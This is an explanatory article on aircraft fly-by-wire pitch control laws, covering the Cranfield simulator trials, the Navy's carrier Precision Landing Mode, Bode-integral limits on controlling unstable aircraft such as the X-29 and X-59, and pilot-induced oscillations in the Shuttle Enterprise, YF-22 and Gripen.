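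The laws differ most visibly when the pilot reduces thrust and leaves the stick alone.

| Law | What the aircraft holds | What happens when thrust falls |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controls | Its trimmed speed | The nose drops and the speed recovers |
| Pitch rate, or C* at approach speed | Nose attitude | The nose stays put, and the aircraft slows and begins to sink |
| Load factor | Flight path | The nose rises to maintain lift, so the aircraft slows further |
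| C*U at approach speed | Attitude at first, then the reference speed | The nose stays put, then drops |

The nose of a load-factor aircraft therefore moves opposite to the way pilots learn in training. Adding speed feedback to a load-factor law makes the nose rise first and drop later, and Gautrey thought this reversal was worse than either response alone because it is hard to predict. At high speed, his load-factor law could also take very little speed feedback before a slow oscillation became unstable. The remaining stick forces were so light that he questioned whether they would work as a reminder to the pilot.

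Flight tests modestly support artificial speed feel. Gautrey cites Dutch trials in a Beech Queen Air, a small piston-engined aircraft, where it reduced airspeed errors and the effort of holding speed. A follow-up in a Fokker F28 jet found a smaller gain in speed control and slightly larger deviations from the glide slope. The F28 pilots preferred a force of one pound for every five knots to either no force or one pound for every two knots.

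### Why landing needs a different law

A conventional aircraft loses speed in the landing flare, so the pilot pulls the stick gradually harder until touchdown. Under a pitch-rate or load-factor law, the pilot pulls to start the nose moving and lets go to stop it. Field's pilots disliked having to ease off the stick in the middle of a landing.

Designers therefore change the control law near the ground. Gautrey's version stored the pitch attitude at 40 feet and then required about one pound of pull for each degree the nose rose above it. The A320's computer feeds in a nose-down command of 2 degrees over 8 seconds, so the pilot has to hold the stick back. The A330 and A340 use speed feedback instead, so the necessary pull grows as the aircraft slows. A law that already has speed feedback, such as C*U, needs no separate landing mode.

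### The Cranfield comparison

Gautrey tested ten pitch laws and the bare airframe of a 100-seat regional jet. Four former Royal Air Force test pilots flew 88 approaches in September and October 1996. Each approach began eight miles from the runway at 140 knots. The pilot coped with the flaps extending, joined the glide slope at about four miles, slowed to 121 knots, corrected a deliberate offset at one mile and tried to land inside a marked zone. The pilots rated each law on the Cooper-Harper scale, where lower is better, and then flew it again with an autothrottle controlling the speed.

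| Law | Pilots | Approach | Flare | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare airframe) | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Pitch rate | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Pitch rate with speed feedback | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| C* | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C*U | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Load factor | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

These are median ratings without the autothrottle. The load-factor law did best, and the pilots said it took the least work. It held the flight path when the flaps extended and when the speed changed, so the pilots had little to correct. All four rated it better overall than the bare airframe, although one pilot evaluated it twice and one of those times gave it a 3, the same as the bare airframe. Most of the improvement came on the approach. In the flare, the bare airframe was already nearly as good as any of the laws.

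Some of these differences may come more from tuning than from the choice of command. A pitch-rate law with angle-of-attack feedback got the worst overall rating, a 5, and the pilot complained that its trim ran too slowly and that it responded too sharply. The simulator also had no motion or turbulence and showed a night-time view, and many landings were hard because pilots could not judge their sink rate. Differences of half a point mean little between laws that only one or two people flew.

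The ranking also didn't hold for other tasks. In an informal trial of air-to-air refuelling, the load-factor law responded noticeably more slowly than the others, and holding position close behind the tanker was much harder with it. Field's pilots had preferred a conventional angle-of-attack response for the approach and landing, while another study of large aircraft that Gautrey cites favoured pitch-rate command with attitude hold. The Cranfield results support load-factor command for a calm approach but don't settle which law an airliner should have.

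The best-rated law also had a drawback. With the autothrottle on, several pilots said they could sit back and let the aircraft fly itself, and some said they let errors build up because they knew they could easily correct them later. Gautrey judged that pitch rate with speed feedback gave the most conventional feel of the laws and kept pilots well aware of their speed.

### Landing on a ship

The US Navy has gone further and lets the stick command the flight path directly. A pilot landing an F/A-18 fighter on an aircraft carrier watches the glide slope, the line-up with the deck and the angle of attack. A test pilot told the Navy's news service that, with the older controls, changing one disturbed the other two. The final approach lasts about 18 seconds, and the ship moves forward and to the right throughout.

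Naval engineers wrote new software, called Magic Carpet and later renamed Precision Landing Mode, for landing the F/A-18 and its electronic-warfare version, the EA-18G, on carriers. A Navy spokesman explained in Route Fifty's *Carrier landings as smooth as magic carpet rides* (2016) that the pilot commands the path angle with the stick and no longer has to work out the pitch attitude and thrust needed to achieve it. The computer allows for the ship's speed and flies a slope of 3.5 degrees. A pilot who drifts low pulls back until the aircraft is on the slope again, then releases the stick.

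Part of the improvement comes from how the aircraft produces the lift. Normally a pilot raises the nose and waits for the angle of attack to increase before the flight path bends. Because of this lag, pilots learn to steer by the nose and let the path follow. The new software also moves the flaps, which changes the lift almost at once. AOPA, the American pilots' association, compares the resulting motion to riding an elevator.

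In AOPA's account, which gives the best-known figures, programme manager Captain David Kindley says a pilot makes 200 to 300 small corrections in the 18 seconds of a conventional approach, about 20 on a first try with Magic Carpet, and fewer than 10 with practice. Touchdown scatter in tests fell from plus or minus 40 feet to plus or minus 18, which on a 3.5-degree slope corresponds to a drop in height error from about 2.4 feet to 1.1. During a five-day sea trial in 2016, crews flew 598 approaches with one miss, although the test pilots deliberately stressed the system and sometimes flew with one engine or degraded controls.

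Comparing the two correction counts may exaggerate the gain. Two or three hundred corrections in 18 seconds is 11 to 17 every second, much faster than anyone can see an error and respond to it, so that total presumably includes every small movement of stick and throttle. The later figure of fewer than 10, about one every two seconds, is a believable count of deliberate corrections. A test pilot quoted in Navy Times' *Navy fighters are one upgrade away from changing carrier aviation forever* (2016) deliberately set up an approach that was too high and off to one side. He said he recovered with half as many corrections as he would have needed before, and that on the old system he would probably have had to abandon the approach. The touchdown scatter is better evidence because it measures where the aircraft landed and doesn't depend on what counts as a correction.

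British engineers had a related problem with the Harrier jump jet. In the hover, its pilot had to work a stick, a throttle and a lever for the jet nozzles with two hands. Researchers at Bedford fitted experimental fly-by-wire controls to the rear seat of a two-seat Harrier, the VAAC Harrier, and kept the ordinary controls in the front seat for a safety pilot. Dan Griffith, one of Gautrey's four evaluators, had been the aircraft's project pilot.

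The F-35B, the vertical-landing version of the F-35 fighter, took its hover controls from this work. One hand controls vertical motion and the other controls speed, whether the aircraft is hovering or flying on its wings. In the hover, pulling the stick back commands a climb and centring it holds the height, so the stick commands velocity, as in the ten-metre move. Harrier pilots had to unlearn a habit, because in a hovering Harrier the stick tilts the aircraft and the throttle controls height. The F-35 programme chose these controls anyway, which suggests that it placed a high value on reducing workload but doesn't show how much the workload fell.

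### What the pilot no longer feels

When a conventional aircraft slows, the pilot has to pull back on the stick, and the size of the pull shows roughly how far the speed has fallen. Under a load-factor law with automatic trim, the computer makes this correction while the stick stays centred. If the aircraft slows from 140 to 121 knots, for example, its lift coefficient has to rise by about 34 percent, and the computer raises the nose to produce the increase. The pilot has to notice the loss of speed on the airspeed display. If the aircraft keeps slowing, envelope protection eventually activates, as a later section explains.

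Instruments can replace some of the missing cues. All four Cranfield pilots wanted the display to show a flight path vector, a symbol that marks where the aircraft is going, because the load-factor law controlled a quantity they couldn't see directly. One pilot especially liked a marker on the airspeed scale that showed the speed he had trimmed for. Pilots were less aware of the aircraft's energy because the simulator's throttle levers didn't move when the autothrottle changed the power.

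Rate command makes it harder for a pilot to feel how much control margin remains. If badly loaded cargo takes up 12 of the elevator's 15 degrees of travel in one direction, a pilot with cables has to hold the stick well off centre and knows that something is wrong. Under rate command, the integral term holds the 12 degrees, the stick is centred, and small inputs work normally until the last 3 degrees are gone. Precision Landing Mode can mask an engine failure in a similar way. In NAVAIR's *Navy’s latest flight control technology sustains safety in the skies* (2021), a Navy officer says approvingly that a single-engine approach in this mode "feels very similar to a dual-engine approach".

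These hidden cues matter most when the computer drops to a simpler law after a fault and the pilot has to fly something closer to the bare airframe. Gautrey ranked his laws by how difficult that change would be. The conventional angle-of-attack law was the easiest to leave, followed by pitch rate or C* with speed feedback, then the same laws without it. The load-factor law, which had the best ratings while it worked, was the hardest, because its pilots would have to start trimming again and relearn how the nose responds during an emergency. Designers of the Tornado fighter had foreseen this problem and made its fly-by-wire and backup modes handle alike, so that crews wouldn't have to learn two ways of flying it.

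Practice is the other protection against such a change, but the Navy now gives its students less practice in landing on ships. The first version of Precision Landing Mode, released in 2016, didn't work when the aircraft had certain failures, so pilots still needed the old technique then. An upgrade delivered in 2020 covers failures too. NAVAIR, the command responsible for naval aircraft, reports that the mode has cut training requirements for carrier qualification by up to 50 percent and that new pilots use it from their first day on the aircraft. Panella and Roberts analysed landing records to find out how much practice pilots need to gain and keep the skill, a question they link directly to the new mode.

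The Navy then removed carrier landings from the basic training of its strike pilots, who fly fighters and electronic-warfare jets. Student strike pilots last qualified on a carrier in March 2025, according to Task & Purpose. Ceder (2025) reports in *Carrier landings no longer required for Navy pilots Wings of Gold* that future pilots of the E-2 radar aircraft and international students still have to qualify on a ship. The Navy told manufacturers of its next training jet that it no longer requires practice landings to touchdown in the trainer because landing modes and simulators have improved, according to a notice quoted in Sandboxx's *The Navy’s plan for its next trainer jet shows how carrier aviation*. Strike pilots now make their first carrier landings after graduation, in the squadrons that prepare them for the fleet.

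## How unstable can an aircraft be and still be controlled?

A flight computer reacts much faster than a pilot, but its sensors, processors and actuators (the hydraulic jacks that move the control surfaces) still take time to respond, and the surfaces can only move so far. The computer loses control if the aircraft diverges faster than this hardware can respond, or if it has already diverged too far for the remaining surface travel to bring it back. Control therefore doesn't fail at a single degree of instability.

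### Bode's sensitivity integral

Feedback suppresses some errors and amplifies others, depending on how fast they oscillate. Engineers measure this effect by the sensitivity S, the ratio of the remaining error to the disturbance or command that caused it. At a frequency where |S| is 0.1, feedback removes nine-tenths of a disturbance, and where |S| is 2, feedback doubles the disturbance. Amplification occurs at frequencies where the correction arrives too late, as a pilot's correction can.

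Designers would like |S| to stay below one at every frequency, but a theorem named after the engineer Hendrik Bode rules this out for real hardware. For a feedback loop with unstable poles p₁, p₂ and so on, where Re(p) is the rate at which each unstable motion grows,

∫₀^∞ ln |S(jω)| dω = π · [Re(p₁) + Re(p₂) + …]

The logarithm of the sensitivity is negative at frequencies where feedback suppresses errors and positive where it amplifies them. A stable aircraft has no unstable poles, so the total over all frequencies is zero, and suppression in one band requires an equal amount of amplification in another. In an unstable aircraft, amplification must exceed suppression by π times the unstable pole. The control law determines at which frequencies the amplification occurs but cannot change the total.

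In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, Stein (1989) proposed calling this quantity "dirt". He compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. Improving control at low frequencies, where the aircraft has to follow the pilot and resist gusts, moves dirt to higher frequencies and makes control worse there. An unstable aircraft starts with more dirt than a stable one.

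The theorem applies to linear systems, in which doubling the input doubles the response, and to loops whose response eventually falls off faster than 1/ω. Any real actuator makes the response fall off that fast. The pitch model worked through earlier doesn't meet this condition, because its elevator responds instantly to the computer's commands. Its sensitivity never exceeds about 1.12, and its integral is slightly below zero instead of the 4.6 that the theorem gives for a pole of 1.45. Adding any actuator lag would bring the integral to 4.6.

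### Available bandwidth

The integral runs over all frequencies, but nearly all the dirt has to fit below a limit that the printed version of the lecture, Stein (2003), calls the available bandwidth, Ωa. Above that limit, physical hardware no longer behaves exactly as designed, and engineers can only make sure that the loop's response dies away. Spreading the dirt in a layer too thin to matter would require the loop to behave exactly as designed over a very wide range of frequencies.

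Balancing a broomstick on the hand shows the effect. The stick's unstable pole, p, is √(g/L), where L is its length, so a short stick falls faster than a long one. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth, Ωa, at 10 to 15 radians per second. If sensitivity is uniform over that range, it equals exp(πp/Ωa). At 12 radians per second this is 2.3 for a one-metre stick, 4.8 for a 27-centimetre stick and more than 13 for a 10-centimetre stick. At such high sensitivities, a slight error in timing or force is enough to make the person drop the stick.

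The 27-centimetre stick has a pole of 6 radians per second, the same as the X-29 at its most unstable. Stein doubted that a pilot could fly that aircraft for very long without automatic help.

### Stein's estimate for the X-29

Grumman built the X-29 to test forward-swept wings and other technologies. Its designers wanted it slightly unstable at supersonic speed to reduce drag. A wing's centre of lift moves forward when an aircraft slows below the speed of sound, so the X-29 was far more unstable in subsonic flight. *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* (Gera, 1986) gives its static margin as nearly −40 percent, against −5 and −8 percent for two earlier unstable research aircraft. At the highest air pressures the X-29 would meet, errors doubled in 0.14 seconds. That corresponds to a pole of about 5, a little below the 6 that Stein used.

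Stein, whose company Honeywell supplied the control hardware and software, looked for the part of the control loop that most limited its bandwidth. He judged the sensors usable up to about 120 radians per second, the airflow up to 100 and the actuators up to 70. The computers ran 80 times a second, which he thought was enough to pass signals faithfully up to 30 or 40 radians per second. A typical fighter's fuselage begins to bend at about 40. He therefore took 40 as the available bandwidth.

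He then assumed a simple shape for the sensitivity. It rises in proportion to frequency up to the performance bandwidth Ω₁, the range over which the aircraft should follow commands well, which he set at 3 radians per second. From there to Ωa it stays level at a peak M, and above Ωa it equals one. Integrating ln |S| gives Ω₁(ln M − 1) for the rising part, (Ωa − Ω₁) ln M for the level part and zero for the rest. Setting the sum equal to πp leads to

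M = exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωa] = exp[(6π + 3)/40] ≈ 1.73

which Stein rounds to 1.75. Nearly all of this comes from the instability. If the designers had asked for no performance at all and wanted only to keep the aircraft from diverging, the peak would still have been 1.60.

A high peak means that the loop is close to instability, and engineers express the distance as margins. The phase margin is the extra lag, measured in degrees of the oscillation, that would make the loop unstable. The gain margins are how far the strength of the feedback could rise or fall before the same thing happened. (An unstable aircraft has both, because feedback that is too weak no longer holds it.) US military specifications asked for 45 degrees of phase and a factor of two in gain either way. A peak of M guarantees a phase margin of at least

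2 · arcsin(1/(2M))

or about 34 degrees for the X-29. This is a guaranteed minimum, and an actual loop can do better. Stein also built a smoother, realizable version of his curve, whose phase margin was 35 degrees.

The calculation takes a few minutes, but the X-29's design teams didn't do it at the start. They used automated design methods and argued for years about what different teams were doing wrong before agreeing that the hardware was the obstacle. The aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the specification. Stein's rule of thumb for later designs is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, compared with less than seven times for the X-29.

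### Grauer's reanalysis

The estimate depends heavily on the available bandwidth being 40. With a bandwidth of 20, the same formula gives a peak of 3.0 and guarantees only 19 degrees of phase margin. In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, a NASA Langley study, Grauer therefore went back to detailed linear models of the X-29 to find out where the 40 came from.

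Grauer confirmed Stein's general conclusion and found 40 an appropriate value. The integral held almost exactly. For one model with an unstable pole of 3.0517, summing the log sensitivity numerically gave 9.5872, which is 3.0517π. The total stayed the same when Grauer added the sensor and filters to the loop and then a compensating network.

Stein's reasons for choosing 40 did not hold up as well. NASA's documents put the X-29's first structural vibrations at about 70 radians per second, and the filters meant to suppress them started at 68. The computer did run 80 times a second, but it alternated between pitch and the other two axes, so each control law ran only 40 times a second. Grauer considers even that rate fast enough by the usual rules.

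In the X-29, the limit came mainly from the actuators, whose response began to lag at about 20 radians per second. With the actuators, airframe and basic control law alone, the effective available bandwidth was about 25 radians per second. The sensor and vibration filters reduced it to about 16. The designers then raised it to about 40 by adding a lead network, a filter that bases the correction partly on where the motion is heading. This change to the control law more than doubled the available bandwidth, which Stein had described as a property of the hardware that no control law could alter.

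Grauer's models also give margins for three flight conditions, under both the main digital system and its analog backup. The last column below converts each phase margin into the extra delay that would reduce it to zero.

| Flight condition and system | Unstable pole (rad/s) | Peak sensitivity | Tolerable gain, relative to design | Phase margin | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.26, digital | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.33 to 4.7 | 49° | 0.20 s |
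| Mach 0.26, backup | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.47 to 10 | 46° | 0.26 s |
| Mach 0.70, digital | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.37 to 2.5 | 45° | 0.09 s |
| Mach 0.70, backup | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.40 to 3.1 | 39° | 0.08 s |
| Mach 0.90, digital | 5.1 | 2.7 | 0.46 to 1.8 | 35° | 0.04 s |
| Mach 0.90, backup | 5.2 | 2.0 | 0.61 to 2.1 | 35° | 0.06 s |

At Mach 0.90 neither system meets the 45-degree phase margin requirement, and each also misses one of the two gain requirements. Between the slowest and fastest conditions, the digital system's phase margin falls by less than a third, but the delay it can tolerate falls from 0.20 to 0.04 seconds, which is less than two cycles of a control law that runs 40 times a second.

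The 35-degree phase margin in the table matches Stein's figure, partly by luck. His formula predicts a peak of 1.6 for a pole of 5.1, but the digital system's peak is 2.7, so by that measure the X-29 was less robust than he thought. A peak of 2.7 guarantees a phase margin of only 21 degrees, and the actual margin happens to be well above that.

### Flying with small margins

In the foreword to *Sweeping forward* (Johnsen, 2013), a NASA history of the X-29 programme, test pilot Rogers Smith recalls reading letters from technical experts who advised against flying the aircraft because they considered it too unstable. The two X-29s made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992, and Stein records that the programme finished without incident.

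Specified margins allow for unknowns such as errors in the predicted aerodynamics or changes over an aircraft's life. The X-29 team reduced this uncertainty by measuring the margins in flight. A pilot moved the stick back and forth at gradually changing frequencies, the aircraft radioed its control signals to the ground, and engineers used them to compute the control loop's response. Gera and Bosworth (1987), in *Dynamic stability and handling qualities tests on a highly augmented, statically unstable airplane*, showed that this method works for a highly unstable aircraft. Gera had already reported that the measured margins matched predictions to within 1.5 decibels (about 19 percent) in gain and 3 degrees in phase. Those results came from the first months of testing, before the X-29 had reached the more critical parts of its flight range.

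The pilot's impressions and ordinary recordings were poorer guides to the remaining margin than the frequency measurements. Gera compared the aircraft's response to a quick stick movement with its response when the loop's gain was 25 percent higher. The difference was much easier to see in the frequency measurements than in the recorded motion. Whenever a measurement disagreed with its prediction, the test team's rule was not to fly any faster or higher until somebody could explain why.

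### The X-59

Grauer's second case is the X-59, which NASA and Lockheed Martin designed to make a quieter sonic boom. Its worst unstable pole is about 3.1 radians per second, roughly half the X-29's, which by itself would make it easier to control. But its structure also starts to vibrate at roughly half the X-29's frequency, about 33 radians per second, and it uses the same F-16 pitch actuator as the X-29. The vibrations are too low in frequency to allow the lead network that helped the X-29.

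An engineer who knew only the hardware might have guessed an available bandwidth of 25 and a performance bandwidth between 1 and 10. With those values, Stein's formula predicts a peak between 1.5 and 2.2 at the most unstable condition. Grauer simulated 203 flight conditions in detail and found such predictions too low. A curve fitted to the simulated peaks reaches about 2.7 at a pole of 3.1, which guarantees only about 22 degrees of phase margin.

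Grauer then calculated the margins directly and found them much better, at around 40 degrees over much of the flight range. They still fell short of the military values in places, but engineers had already set lower requirements for the X-59 because the standard ones allow for the full service life of a military aircraft. Grauer judged the margins acceptable. The formula had underestimated the peak, and the guarantee based on the peak understated the margins.

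Grauer concludes that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design, and prefers conventional analysis of detailed models. The method's weak points are the straight-line sensitivity curve and the single value of Ωa used in it. Stein used the method as an early warning, and it is still useful for that. With it, the X-29's designers could have seen within minutes that the aircraft would be difficult to control, but they could not have determined whether the margin would be 30 degrees or 40.

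### Running out of elevator

The analysis so far assumes that the control surfaces can move as far as the computer commands. Bode's integral doesn't account for limits on surface travel, so a loop with excellent stability margins can still lose control of the aircraft after a large enough disturbance.

The earlier pitch model is simple enough to show exactly where this happens. Its equations were a′ = −a + q and q′ = 6a − q − 10d, with a the angle of attack in degrees, q the pitch rate in degrees per second and d the elevator angle. The combination z = 2.45a + q isolates the unstable part of the motion, because the two equations together give

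z′ = 1.45z − 10d

Suppose the elevator has only 5 degrees of nose-down travel left. The most the computer can subtract is 50, so z shrinks only if 1.45z is less than 50, or z is below 34.5. The boundary is therefore the line

2.45a + q = 34.5

which runs through an angle of attack of 10 degrees and a pitch rate of 10 degrees per second. At that point full elevator exactly balances the instability, and the aircraft keeps pitching up at the same rate. If either number is any higher and the other no lower, no control law can recover it. The law in the earlier example would ask for 17 degrees of elevator there and get 5.

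The boundary is hard to recognize from the motion. An aircraft at 13 degrees with no pitch rate is inside it, and full elevator brings the angle down to about 5 degrees in 1.5 seconds. At 15 degrees the aircraft is outside the boundary, but full elevator still reduces the angle at first, to 11.7 degrees after 0.6 seconds, and a pilot watching the instrument would think the recovery was working. Then the angle rises again, passing 14 degrees at 1.5 seconds and 18 degrees at 2 seconds.

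The recoverable region shrinks in proportion to the remaining elevator travel. If badly loaded cargo leaves 3 degrees of travel, the boundary passes through 6 degrees and 6 degrees per second. Delay also shrinks the region. If the elevator stays at its trimmed position for the first 0.3 seconds, z grows by a factor of 1.54 before the correction begins, and about a third of the region is lost. A naturally stable aircraft has no such boundary in a model of this kind, because it would return to trim even with the elevator fixed.

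Stein points out that no controller with limited authority can stabilize an unstable system from every starting condition. The same is true when the limit is on how fast the control surfaces move, which matters for the oscillations in the next section. He concludes that designers have to limit what the operator can command and check that the worst outside disturbance can't push the system beyond the conditions from which the controller can recover.

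Stein's starkest example is the Chernobyl reactor, which was unstable at low power because more steam in its core strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. In what he calls a very simplified reading of the 1986 accident, the power was doubling every 0.35 to 0.46 seconds near the end. The automatic controller drove in all three available banks of control rods at full speed, but they had too little effect and moved too slowly. Written rules forbade sustained running at such low power, but no reliable hardware enforced them. The operators had also switched off automatic shutdown circuits that, in his view, could still have stopped the reactor in time.

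## Why do pilots and flight computers sometimes drive each other into oscillation?

In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot tries to stop the aircraft's swings but sustains them, because each correction takes effect so late that it adds to the next swing. The flight computer can make this worse by adding more delay. The most destructive cases have involved rate limiting, in which the computer commands a control surface to move faster than its actuator can drive it.

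### How corrections sustain an oscillation

Suppose the nose is slightly low and the pilot pulls back on the stick. For the first few tenths of a second nothing seems to happen, so the pilot pulls harder. The nose then responds to the whole pull and rises past the target. The pilot pushes, again sees no immediate response, pushes harder, and sends the nose further below the target than it was at the start.

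The oscillation sustains itself when the aircraft's motion lags the stick by half a cycle. The pilot pulls hardest when the nose is lowest, which makes sense at that moment. But the pull takes half a cycle to have its full effect, and by then the nose is at the top of its swing.

In McRuer and Krendel's crossover model, the swings die out if the pilot's correction rate multiplied by the delay is less than 1.57. A pilot who corrects at 4 radians per second with a delay of 0.3 seconds is within that limit, because the product is 1.2. Another 0.1 seconds of delay raises it to 1.6, and the swings slowly grow, with a period of about 1.6 seconds. If the pilot then corrects harder, at 5 radians per second, the swings roughly double in size each cycle. They would die out if the pilot eased off to 3 radians per second, but few pilots will do that just above a runway.

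In *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, Klyde (2022) reserves the term for oscillations that have this half-cycle lag, are large enough for the pilot to notice, and affect the task. The definition excludes a student's ballooning once or twice on landing, and the swinging of an aircraft that continues after the pilot has stopped trying to control it.

Most susceptible aircraft fly normally most of the time because an oscillation also needs a demanding task and a trigger, such as a gust. Per-Olov Elgcrona and Erik Kullberg, engineers at the Swedish manufacturer Saab, give this explanation in AGARD's *Flight Vehicle Integration Panel Workshop on Pilot Induced Oscillations* (1995), the report of a NATO research group. Designers can consistently control only the aircraft, not the task or the trigger.

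The workshop's editor objected to the name "pilot-induced oscillation" because it blames the pilot. When the XF-89 fighter oscillated during a dive recovery, the remedy was to replace the test pilot with one who flew more gently. The editor preferred "aircraft-pilot coupling" and saw these events as failures of the design process, although not everyone at the workshop accepted the new name.

### Three categories

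Engineers sort these oscillations by how far the combined system of pilot and aircraft departs from linear behaviour. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) describes the usual three categories. In Category I, the system is essentially linear, so the delay is the same for large and small stick movements. Typical causes are slow filters and an oversensitive stick. In Category II, the main nonlinearity is a limit on how far or how fast a control surface can move, and the delay depends on the size of the stick movements. In Category III, the aircraft's response or the pilot's way of flying changes partway through, for example when the computer switches control laws.

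According to Klyde, Category I oscillations are the most common in flight research but the least common in operational flying, while Category II oscillations account for most of the severe cases.

A pilot can also sustain an oscillation involuntarily. An AGARD paper by Captain W. J. Norton of the US Air Force describes how vibrations of the V-22 tilt-rotor's wings shook the pilot's arm, which moved the controls and kept the wings vibrating. One oscillation ran at 4.3 cycles per second, faster than a person can deliberately move a stick. The problem affected some pilots and not others, partly because of differences in their build. Filters that blocked the pilot's input at the frequencies of the vibrations largely solved it.

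### What a rate limit does to the delay

Suppose the computer demands that a control surface swing back and forth by A degrees each way at ω radians per second. The fastest part of that movement is Aω degrees per second. If the actuator can manage only V degrees per second, it saturates when

ω > V/A

For a swing of 20 degrees and an actuator limited to 60 degrees per second, that happens above 3 radians per second.

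At 6 radians per second the demand peaks at 120 degrees per second, twice what the actuator can deliver. The surface then moves at a constant 60 degrees per second, first one way and then the other. Half a cycle lasts 0.52 seconds, so the surface covers 31.4 degrees in that time, or 15.7 degrees either side of centre. When the demand reverses, the surface is still catching up with it. The surface turns round only when the returning demand meets it at 15.7 degrees, which gives a lag of

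φ = arccos(πV / 2Aω) = arccos(0.785) ≈ 38°

At this frequency, 38 degrees is about 0.11 seconds of added delay. (The formula applies once the surface is moving at its limit all the time, which requires Aω to be more than about 1.9 times V.)

The next table keeps the frequency at 6 radians per second and changes the size of the demand.

| Demand, each way | Surface travel, each way | Lag | Added delay |
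|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 10° | none | none |
| 20° | 15.7° | 38° | 0.11 s |
| 30° | 15.7° | 58° | 0.17 s |

Going from 20 to 30 degrees adds delay but no extra movement. The delay therefore appears when the pilot is working hardest, and a pilot who has been flying gently gets no warning of it. At the rate Hoh and Mitchell cite, a delay of 0.11 seconds would worsen an aircraft's handling by about two points on the Cooper-Harper scale.

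A design can pass every linear test and still oscillate with a pilot at the controls. Klyde gives the example of the X-15 rocket plane, which oscillated severely in the landing flare on its first flight in 1959. Standard linear measures predict that it would handle well. When Klyde included the actuator's rate limit, the analysis predicted the oscillation, at a much lower frequency than a linear calculation would give.

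The consequences are worse on an unstable aircraft because the computer's stabilizing corrections go through the same actuators as the pilot's commands. If the pilot's demand already has the actuators moving as fast as they can, the corrections arrive late too. The X-29's main system could tolerate only about 0.04 seconds of extra delay at Mach 0.90, so an added 0.11 seconds would have far exceeded its limit.

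### The Shuttle Enterprise, 1977

NASA tested the Space Shuttle's landing with Enterprise, an unpowered orbiter released from the back of a Boeing 747. The first four landings, on a dry lakebed, went well, and pilots rated the orbiter's pitch control at about 2 on the Cooper-Harper scale. On the fifth flight, on 26 October 1977, Fred Haise tried to land at a precise point on a concrete runway while carrying more energy than planned.

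Smith (1981), in *Analysis of a Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation*, reconstructed what happened. To control the sink rate, the pilot moved the stick back and forth through more than 20 degrees, about once every two seconds. The elevons, wing surfaces that control both pitch and roll, reached their software limit of 20 degrees per second. The software gave priority to pitch, which left too little elevon movement for roll. When the main wheels touched and the aircraft rolled to the right, a second oscillation began in roll. Together, the two oscillations lasted more than 12 seconds.

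Smith calculated that stick movements of 10 degrees each way would drive the elevons to their rate limit at 2.5 to 3 radians per second. The pilot's inputs were at about 3.1 radians per second. Smith estimated that rate limiting could add some 50 degrees of lag to the pitch-rate response, or nearly 0.3 seconds at that frequency. The augmentation loop may already have contained up to 0.38 seconds of delay.

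Two other features made the landing harder. The stick became more sensitive the further it moved, so a growing oscillation also raised the pilot's effective gain. And raising the elevons to pitch the nose up reduced the wing's lift at first. Powers's *Low-Speed Longitudinal Orbiter Flying Qualities* notes that the pilot sat near the point the orbiter rotated about and felt no vertical motion for about half a second after moving the stick.

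Engineers made several changes before the Shuttle's first orbital flight in 1981. They added a filter that detected rapid back-and-forth stick movements and made the stick less sensitive while they lasted. *Design of a Nonlinear Adaptive Filter for Suppression of Shuttle Pilot-Induced Oscillation* (Smith and Edwards, 1980) describes the filter's design. They also doubled the stick forces, revised the priority between pitch and roll, and slightly reduced the gains. Pilots no longer had to land at a fixed point, because the new procedure based touchdown on speed.

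These measures made an oscillation less likely and less violent, but they left the underlying response largely unchanged. Powers writes that the filter gave some protection but did not significantly improve the orbiter's handling. After more than a decade of routine Shuttle landings, participants at the AGARD workshop still said that the orbiter failed every available criterion and depended on careful flying by experienced pilots.

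### The YF-22, 1992

On 25 April 1992, Lockheed test pilot Thomas Morgenfeld made a second low pass in the YF-22 fighter prototype over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base in front of the press. As he began to climb away, he raised the landing gear and pushed the stick forward. Raising the gear changed a gain in the control system, and the nose dropped further than he intended. He could clearly see the ground approaching, so he pulled the stick back. The actuators reached their rate limits, the pitch oscillation grew, and the aircraft came down on its belly and burned. Morgenfeld escaped with minor injuries.

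The AGARD historical survey puts the F-22 prototype's accident in Category III because the aircraft's response changed during the event, although rate limiting also played a large part. The Los Angeles Times' *Prototype F-22 Fighter Burns After Emergency Landing* reported that the Air Force at first spoke of "uncommanded oscillations". That matches how the accident felt to the pilot, Morgenfeld, who told investigators that he felt disconnected from the stick. He thought something had broken, so he had no reason to ease off the controls.

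Investigators concluded that the YF-22 had been in a condition very prone to pilot-induced oscillation, according to Dornheim's *Report Pinpoints Factors Leading to YF-22 Crash* (1992) in Aviation Week. AGARD adds that nobody had evaluated that condition before. It is less clear what Lockheed changed afterwards than what went wrong, but the production aircraft still had the problem to some degree.

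In September 2004, an F-22 (then called the F/A-22) flew through the wake of an F-16 and began a growing pitch oscillation. FlightGlobal's *Wake turbulence led to overstressing and $3.6 million-worth of damage to airframe* reports that its tail surfaces moved up and down at their maximum rate but could not stop the oscillation. The pilot's inputs were appropriate for the motion he felt. The aircraft landed safely. An investigation board blamed the flight control system, according to the U.S. Air Force's *flight control deficiency causes Raptor damage* (2005).

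### The Gripen, 1989 and 1993

Saab's JAS 39 Gripen fighter crashed twice, first in 1989 (the AGARD workshop's list of films has 1990), as the pilot approached to land in gusty air. The control laws exaggerated the aircraft's tendency to roll in a side gust, and a small movement of the aircraft's miniature stick was enough to command full control. The pilot's roll corrections drove the actuators to their rate limits. The oscillation spread from roll to pitch, and the aircraft hit the ground and rolled over.

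Saab's engineers had known before the flight that the design was sensitive, but nobody had changed it in time. After the flight they reduced the gains, which also made the aircraft less agile at low speed. They examined about 1,000 landings for each version of the control law, with various gusts and stick movements, to measure how close it came to rate limiting.

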